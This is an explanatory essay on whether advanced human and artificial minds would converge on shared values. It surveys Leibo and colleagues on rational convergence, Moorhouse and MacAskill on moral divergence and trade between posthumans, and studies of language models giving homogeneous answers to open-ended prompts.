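Many people who expect minds to agree assume that disagreement is a kind of mistake. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would reach a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still get a consistent geometry. They think people can likewise work out how to make AI safe without assuming that everyone would eventually agree.

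One of their examples of the assumption is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". He described this as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had improved in other ways. By then he had moved far from Externalism, because the right goal now depended on what humans would want. But his proposal still required people's improved wishes to fit together.

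Leibo and colleagues argue that deep disagreements survive more education, more information and more time to think. Some people think a fair division gives everyone the same amount, while others think it should follow need, effort or rank. Christians believe each person has a soul, which Buddhists deny. Societies stay together anyway through courts, legislatures, property rules and habits of compromise. The quilt in the paper's title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral progress was more like sewing different patches together than seeing a single truth more clearly.

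This is good evidence that people can live together without agreeing, but weaker evidence about minds that could think for a million years. Leibo and colleagues also go further than they need to by arguing that what counts as evidence depends on culture, so they don't assume agreement even about facts. But a probe built on wrong physics won't arrive, whatever its builders count as evidence, so minds that explore space will have to agree about a lot of physics. Nothing tests goals in the same way, except that minds with some goals may grow faster than minds with others.

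They also argue, separately, for building many AI systems instead of one. A single system that serves everybody has to behave acceptably in the strictest setting, so it becomes bland. A rude joke may be fine from an assistant that helps to write comedy, but not from one that gives technical support. Specialised systems could therefore do better than a general system with all the same abilities. A tradeoff like this preserves variety, though it would disappear if the general system could always identify its setting and adapt its manner.

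Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why today's agreement may not last. People with very different moral views want health, wealth and freedom, because these help with almost any aim. Once everyone has as much of them as they can use, people will turn to what they want for its own sake. One person may think that only pleasure matters, and another that only getting what you want matters. Like Bostrom's minds, they would behave alike at first and differently later. Both would start by curing diseases, but the first might then turn life into unchanging bliss with hardly any wishes left, and the second would think that life had lost most of its value.

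They compare moral reflection to a walk. If two people leave the same spot in directions that differ by one degree, they will be 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and nearly 3 kilometres apart after 100 miles. People have done little moral reflection so far, so their views may diverge even if they are close now. The comparison assumes that the walkers have nothing to steer by. If both could see the same tower and wanted to reach it, they would end up together even if they had started far apart.

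Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued about whether there is such a tower, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would converge either way. If there is a correct morality, they think it would probably seem alien to most people, who might learn what it required and ignore it, or avoid learning it in case it changed what they wanted. If there is no correct morality, people have to decide for themselves how to reflect, and nothing makes them decide the same way. Even two people who concluded that they should create as much happiness as possible would still have to agree on which experiences are happiest and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

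This argument works best against the claim that advanced minds will agree exactly. Exact agreement matters to Moorhouse and MacAskill because they think only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best. But much rougher agreement could make a society simple. If nine tenths of the universe went to slightly different kinds of bliss, most people today would call the result uniform, even if supporters of each kind thought the others were wasting their resources.

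Human values seem to have become more alike in some respects. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite the World Values Survey, which shows that as countries industrialise and later move into knowledge work, they tend to become more secular and to care more about self-expression. Most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic. But this could have happened without people discovering a moral truth. Countries with certain values may have happened to industrialise first and win the major wars, industrial economies may reward those values, or countries may conform to trade and avoid conflict.

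Conformity can turn into sincere belief. The Mormon church defended polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A few large powers might change a posthuman society's values in the same way, through pressure rather than argument. But a trend toward shared values that depends on trade, or on an economy that needs human workers, could stop when those conditions change.

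### Language models that answer alike

Language models let researchers compare many artificial minds directly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests that have no single right answer, such as writing a motto for a social media page. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. The researchers used software to turn every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest score. Answers paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

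When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the same motto, word for word. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly described it as a river and less often as a weaver.

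Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers exaggerate the sameness. Any two answers to the same request share a subject and a form, so they will look more alike than answers to different requests. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers expressing different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs still scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that score two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. But neither team collected human answers, and people asked for a metaphor about time might also think of a river.

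Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about twelve subjects, and the answers about time were among the least varied. A river appeared in about 80 per cent of these 750 answers. The rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, though many of the rarer ideas came from a few models that offered a list instead of choosing one. Among answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number of ideas was only 1.86. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't claim to show that there isn't one.

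Reasoning is unlikely to have caused this sameness, whatever its exact extent. Nothing about time makes "river" the correct metaphor, so models that agree on it probably haven't discovered anything. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear but suggest that developers may use similar training data or text generated by other models. If so, the models are alike because their training was alike. A better test of convergence would be to train models on separate bodies of text, by different methods, and see whether they came to want the same things as they became more capable.

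A shared origin could still make a posthuman society uniform. If nearly all later minds came from a few uploads or machines, the tastes of those few could spread through the galaxy without being correct. Such sameness might be easier to reverse than agreement based on reasons. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a change in the wording of the request reliably made the models' answers more varied, so the models could already produce other ideas but had to be asked for them.

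### Trading without agreeing

Even if minds don't come to want the same things, each may spend more simply as it gets richer. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people tire of some things faster than others. An extra house means little to someone who has ten, but someone who wants to create happy lives may value the millionth as much as the first. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 100 × √*x* from spending *x* units of money on personal comforts, plus 1 for each unit spent on a cause. Someone with 2,000 units will spend them all on comforts, while someone with a million will spend 2,500 on comforts and the remaining 99.75 per cent on the cause.

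The cause need not be generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who might want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to themselves. If every owner did this, each territory would be nearly uniform, but the territories would differ as much as the causes did. The number of causes could fall over time, because more patient owners would save more and end up with a larger share.

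Owners with different causes can also trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a millionaire who wants every Roman coin that shows Julius Caesar. He could buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because their owners would rather have his money. People with different moral priorities can trade too. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. Among posthumans, a group that wanted to keep Earth's forests could offer its claim to some distant stars to a group that only wanted computing power, and the second group might gladly accept.

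Trade of this kind depends on wanting different things. Minds that all wanted the universe to contain as much happiness as possible could cooperate completely, but minds that each wanted to own more galaxies than anyone else would fight over them, even though they too had the same goal.
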